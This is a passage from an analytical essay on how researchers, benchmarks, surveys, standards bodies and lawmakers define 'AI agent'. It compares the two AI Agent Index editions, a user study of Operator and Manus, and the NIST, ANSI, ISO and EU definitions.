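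Bent answers the objection that five dimensions oversimplify by saying that researchers can add more. That is fair, but every addition makes it harder to compare one team's descriptions with another's. Existing schemes already differ in a similar way. Bent grades systems on five dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them on four. Staufer and colleagues selected products for their index using a different set of four properties, which only partly overlaps with Bent's.

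Willison reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He had once asked people on Twitter what an agent was and received 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025, when he adopted his tools-in-a-loop definition, he could say "agent" in conversation without stopping to define it.

Willison's evidence is a few weeks of his own conversations, and he claims agreement only among engineers who build with language models. He expects people outside that group to talk about travel agents or replacements for human staff. He particularly dislikes the second idea, because software can't be accountable for a mistake as an employee can. He also calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knows of. Its chief executive describes agents as systems that work independently, its product "ChatGPT agent" operates a web browser, and its Agents SDK, a kit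 for developers, comes closest to Willison's loop. One system could fit all three descriptions, but a customer who knows only one of them may not recognise the others.

A year later, Lassiter and Bent could still quote a 2026 textbook that mentions "network optimization" among an agent's abilities, and a research article in which agents communicate with other agents. This doesn't refute Willison, because people in one trade can share a meaning for a word that still misleads people who use it in another. An engineer who hears "agent" from another engineer learns something definite about the software, but a buyer who has never seen the product learns much less when a sales team uses the word.

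### Two editions of one index

The AI Agent Index lets us compare a loose definition with a stricter one, because overlapping teams applied them in successive years. For 2024, Casper and colleagues admitted 67 systems on a flexible reading of four properties. For 2025, Staufer and colleagues applied the stricter rule to 95 candidates and kept 30.

The total fell by more than half because the rules changed, not because there were fewer agents. By the later team's count, over twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Of the 30 products, 24 had either appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Only some of the rule changes concerned agency.

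| Rule | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | What the change affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of properties | A combination of four, each a matter of degree | All four of a revised set | Agency |
| Autonomy | Little or no human mediation | Does most tasks alone, with input on critical decisions | Agency |
| Planning | Makes plans and carries them out | At least three autonomous tool calls, from a high-level task | Agency |
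| Effect on the world | Can affect it directly | Write access to a computer and a choice of tools | Agency |
| Breadth | A diverse range of tasks, though most entries had a speciality | Adapts to related tasks, and is general-purpose in practice | Agency and scope |
| Importance | Open source, or in commercial or other consequential use | Public interest, a valuable developer or a prominent one | Scope |
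| Availability | Deployed or open source, with a few announced products | Public, and usable without software engineering | Scope |
| Tools for building agents | Only those with a qualifying main system | Platforms that let customers set up agents easily | Scope |

In the 2025 rules, Staufer and colleagues list generality among the criteria for agency. They also require general-purpose use separately, for the practical purpose of limiting the index to agents with the broadest impact.

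When the shop's parcel service ran as a loop, its model made three tool calls on its own. That meets the agency tests' three-call minimum, but every call only read information, so the service fails the requirement for write access. If the shop added a tool for changing delivery addresses, the service would meet that requirement but would probably fail on generality, because it handles only parcels.

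Even the stricter rules leave much to judgement. Staufer and colleagues require "at least intermediate autonomy", which they explain in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's words as doing the majority of tasks independently. They equate this with level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user and the agent plan and work together. A system that does most tasks alone sounds more like level 3 or 4. An agent must also be "reliably" capable of three autonomous tool calls, but the team worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments to measure reliability.

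The looseness also affects which products are considered before anyone applies the criteria. The team found candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most significant AI agents that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", and then compared the results with other lists. A product that nobody describes as an agent was therefore unlikely to come up, even if it would have met the criteria.

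Products also change while keeping their names. In 2024, Casper and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o as the threshold that systems had to exceed. By 2025, ChatGPT had gained new tools and was one of the 30 systems included. IBM WatsonX fell short of the threshold in 2024, but an IBM watsonx product is in the later edition. It may be a different product under the same brand, or IBM may have added to it. Either way, comparing the two editions doesn't show how a fixed set of systems developed.

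Percentages from the two editions are also hard to compare, because the 2025 rules favour well-known products and valuable companies. In 2024, 49% of the systems had released code. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of 30, or 23%, had published the framework or harness. Academic groups had made 18 of the 2024 systems and released code for 16 of them, while companies had released code for only 17 of the other 49, or 35%. Leaving out the academic systems would therefore lower the share from 49% to 35%, which is more than half of the fall, even if companies had become no more secretive.

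The apparent improvement in safety policies is just as doubtful. In the first edition, 13 of the 67 systems had a formal safety policy, while in the second, 15 of the 30 referred to a safety framework. But a system could qualify for the second edition if its developer had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies promise to publish such a framework. This selection rule may explain much of the improvement.

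Some findings were similar under both sets of rules. Casper and colleagues found public reports of external safety testing for 6 of 67 systems (9%), and Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for 3 of 30 (10%). Because the two samples were chosen so differently, this agreement makes it more likely that such testing really is rare. This is a point in favour of a loose definition, because neither team had to settle what an agent is to discover how rare the testing was.

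### Benchmarks under one name

Teams that build agent benchmarks choose different abilities to test. Lassiter and Bent describe MMAU, which tests understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving and self-correction, but doesn't put agents in an interactive environment. A chatbot without tools could do well on this kind of test, although Bent doesn't count such a chatbot as an agent.

They also list two kinds of question-answering task under navigation. Suppose the question is which room the blue couch is in. In embodied question answering, the system has to move through an unfamiliar house until it finds the couch. In visual question answering, it has to answer from a fixed view. The system can be called an "agent" in both tasks, but only the embodied task tests whether it can act to find out what it needs to know.

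Even tests of one ability can give very different impressions of the same run. MultiCAT-Bench, for example, measures tool use in several ways, which could disagree about a model that makes two of a task's three required tool calls correctly, omits the third and makes no other calls.

- Accuracy counts only fully correct responses, so the score is 0.
- Precision is the share of the model's calls that were correct, which is 2/2, or 1.
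- Recall is the share of the required calls that the model made correctly, which is 2/3, or about 0.67.
- F1, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3), or 0.8.

Someone who sees only the label "tool-use score" could therefore interpret it as anything from complete failure to perfection. Agreeing on a definition of "agent" wouldn't solve that, because people would still have to choose a measure.

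Lassiter and Bent criticize Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard for measuring specific skills, such as competitive programming, rather than components of agency. That criticism seems weak, because someone buying a coding tool wants to know how well it codes. But it is a mistake to take the score as evidence about agents in general, and Bent's advice to state what a test covers would guard against that without making all benchmarks alike. Scaffolding also affects scores, which is another reason to state exactly which system was tested.

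### What adoption figures count

A loose definition causes more problems for adoption surveys than for benchmarks, because survey respondents also have to interpret the word "agent". Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. They warn that such reports are open to conflicts of interest and hype, but they do not report what definition, if any, respondents saw.

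A survey might include three companies, one that uses a chatbot to draft letters, one that has a fixed workflow for answering complaints, and one that lets a coding agent repair its software. If all three say they use agents, adoption is 100%. If they follow Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, only the third says yes, and adoption is 33%. Managers who take "agent" to mean replacement staff, as Willison suspects many do, might say no at all three companies. "Experimenting" could also cover anything from one curious employee to a large trial.

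A definition printed above the question would help if respondents read it and know how their software works. Many managers couldn't say whether a product they bought follows fixed code paths. A survey would probably get more reliable answers by asking about things they can observe, such as whether the software changed a customer's record last month without anyone's approval.

A survey that repeats the same loose question every year can also mislead. If more managers start calling their existing software an agent, reported adoption will rise even if they adopt no new software. Whether results can be compared across years depends on whether respondents understood the question the same way each time, as well as on its wording.

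Counts of academic papers have this fault too. The sharp rise that Staufer and colleagues report is in the use of two phrases, "AI agent" and "agentic AI". It surely reflects more research, but a team that once described its system as a language model with tools may now call it an agentic system. A paper on reinforcement learning can also discuss "the agent" throughout without using either phrase.

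### What people expected of two agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) warn in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* that many products sold as AI agents may not fully have any of the properties the researchers expect of an agent, such as acting in an environment or working through several steps. They collected 102 consumer products whose makers or listings described them as AI agents or something equivalent, and sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides and websites, and research or advice.

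But they coded what the marketing claimed and didn't test all 102 products, so their collection doesn't show how common relabelling is. Casper and colleagues name some possible cases. They put "agentic" in quotation marks when describing the many customer-service systems that didn't qualify for their index, and they judged Talkdesk and Vonage AI Virtual Assistant, among other systems, no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. Even so, a product's label isn't dishonest just because the product didn't meet the criteria researchers set for their own index.

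Shome and colleagues also watched 31 people use two products that clearly met their standard for an agent, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each had an hour to attempt two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterwards.

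Most participants finished their tasks reasonably well, though the researchers had chosen easy ones. But they often misunderstood how the agent worked. Some thought they had to give it one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated that as the whole job. Others wrote long, careful prompts because they feared that a small omission would make the agent do the wrong thing. Shome and colleagues call this hesitation "prompt gambling". One participant had expected to supply material for the slides and was pleased that the agent did the research itself.

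When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." Of the 31 participants, 14 ran into at least one operational error, and some didn't notice the error because Operator tended to freeze without an error message.

Products sharing the label also had quite different strengths. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Manus averaged 90.6 for making slides and Operator 69.8. For planning a holiday, Operator scored higher, averaging 88.8 to Manus's 78.0. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a buyer who knew only that both products were agents couldn't have known which one to use for slides.

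Lassiter and Bent use this study to argue that ambiguity about the word "agent" shapes people's expectations and trust. The study doesn't test that, because nobody used the same product under another name and, as Shome and colleagues acknowledge, there was no chatbot for comparison. Participants' chatbot habits could explain many of the mistakes just as well, since a chatbot does wait for the next step.

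A stricter definition wouldn't have helped these users much, because Operator and Manus would meet almost any definition of an agent. The users needed to know what the product could do, when they would have to step in, and how to stop it. A description of the user's role, like the levels that Feng and colleagues propose, would have covered some of this. Researchers could test whether the label matters by giving two groups the same product, calling it an agent for one group and an assistant for the other, and comparing what each group expects before using it.

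### Definitions in official texts

Standards bodies and lawmakers have more reason to be exact. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It describes agent systems by function, as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". The next sentence adds structural requirements, which are at least one generative AI model (a model that produces content such as text) and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

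Together, these sentences require a system to meet both halves of the two-part description, though the word "discretionary" makes the structural half partly about function. A fixed workflow has a model and tools but no discretion over the order of steps, so it does not qualify. The request also excludes chatbots, and systems that look up documents before answering, if they are "not orchestrated to act autonomously".

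NIST further limits its request, though not the definition, to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. A research system whose subagents only read web pages and write a report might therefore count as an agent but fall outside the request. That may leave out too much for a study of security, because a system that only reads can still leak a secret by putting it in a search query.

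When the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, announced the request to its members, it changed the wording and described agent systems as designed to "perceive their environment, make decisions, and take actions to achieve specific goals" (ANSI, 2026). This description doesn't mention a generative model or scaffolding, so an engineer who works on driverless cars might reasonably feel invited to respond, but would probably have ignored the request as originally worded.

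The mismatch seems to have done little harm. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that existing security principles need some adaptation. A request for comments can use a loose definition because the agency can set aside irrelevant replies. But we can't tell from the replies whether everyone who agreed had the same systems in mind.

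ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines an AI agent entirely by function, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition with a goal added. The ISO definition would have needed no revision when language models arrived, but it also covers a thermostat if the chosen temperature counts as a goal.

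The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" but has no separate definition of an AI agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. The level of autonomy can vary, so this criterion does little to separate agents from anything else. The requirement that a system infer narrows the definition most, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

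Here is how the four texts would sort the seven test systems, with some guesswork:

| System | NIST | ANSI | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU "AI system" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo car | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Fixed workflow | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, through its model |
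| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrating model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four definitions include the coding agent and the orchestrating model. They differ on older and narrower systems, which matters a good deal in a law about road safety but very little in a request for advice on language-model security.

### Certainty, evasion and obsolescence

Companies want to know in advance whether a legal duty applies to them. Structural definitions make this easier, because a company can check whether its system has a generative model, scaffolding and tools. It is harder to check whether a system is "autonomous" or "discretionary", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about one that acts alone for an hour and then asks for approval.

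But a company can redesign its product to fall outside an exact rule. Suppose a law used the threshold from the 2025 AI Agent Index and covered any system that can make three autonomous tool calls. The parcel service makes three, but its programmers could combine the lookups into a single tool. The model would then make one call, the customer would get the same answer, and the law would no longer apply.

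This can also happen without any intent to evade. A coding agent can write a script that edits 50 files and run it with a single call. As models get better at writing such scripts, the number of calls becomes a worse measure of how much a system does unaided. The creators of an index can revise a threshold like this every year, while legislators usually take much longer. Staufer and colleagues, for example, substantially revised the previous edition's criteria.

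A requirement for a generative model could become outdated in the same way, because it would exclude the household robot that had learned only housework. A functional rule would still cover that robot, but it would leave borderline cases uncertain and probably require more testing, because someone has to establish what the robot does without help.

One dispute shows how much can depend on what people mean by "agent". Website owners often use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Perplexity, whose Comet browser carries out tasks for its users, argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for someone, so the restrictions on automated scraping shouldn't apply. Amazon objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025.

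Perplexity relies on the old idea of an agent as someone who acts for a principal, while Amazon's complaint concerns software that acts by itself on another company's website. Comet could be an agent in both senses, since it acts at a user's request and Staufer and colleagues place it at the highest level of autonomy in their index. Whether a shop must admit such software depends on what permission the user can pass on and what the shop can refuse, not on how "agent" is defined.

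The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general and bases many of its duties on what people use them for, so a court applying it to a hiring tool doesn't have to decide whether the tool is an agent. This makes the law hard to evade by relabelling a product, and slow to go out of date. But some problems are specific to software that acts, such as whether it identifies itself to websites or how a person can stop it. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while 4 that could run autonomously had none.

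Lawmakers could write rules for those problems without using the word "agent". A rule might require any software that buys something on a person's behalf to identify itself to the seller and keep a record of the purchase. A company couldn't escape the rule by combining tools or changing models; it would have to stop its software from buying things. But that rule wouldn't cover software that deletes a database. Lawmakers would have to foresee each kind of action that needed a rule, and some harmful actions would go uncovered until they had hurt someone.
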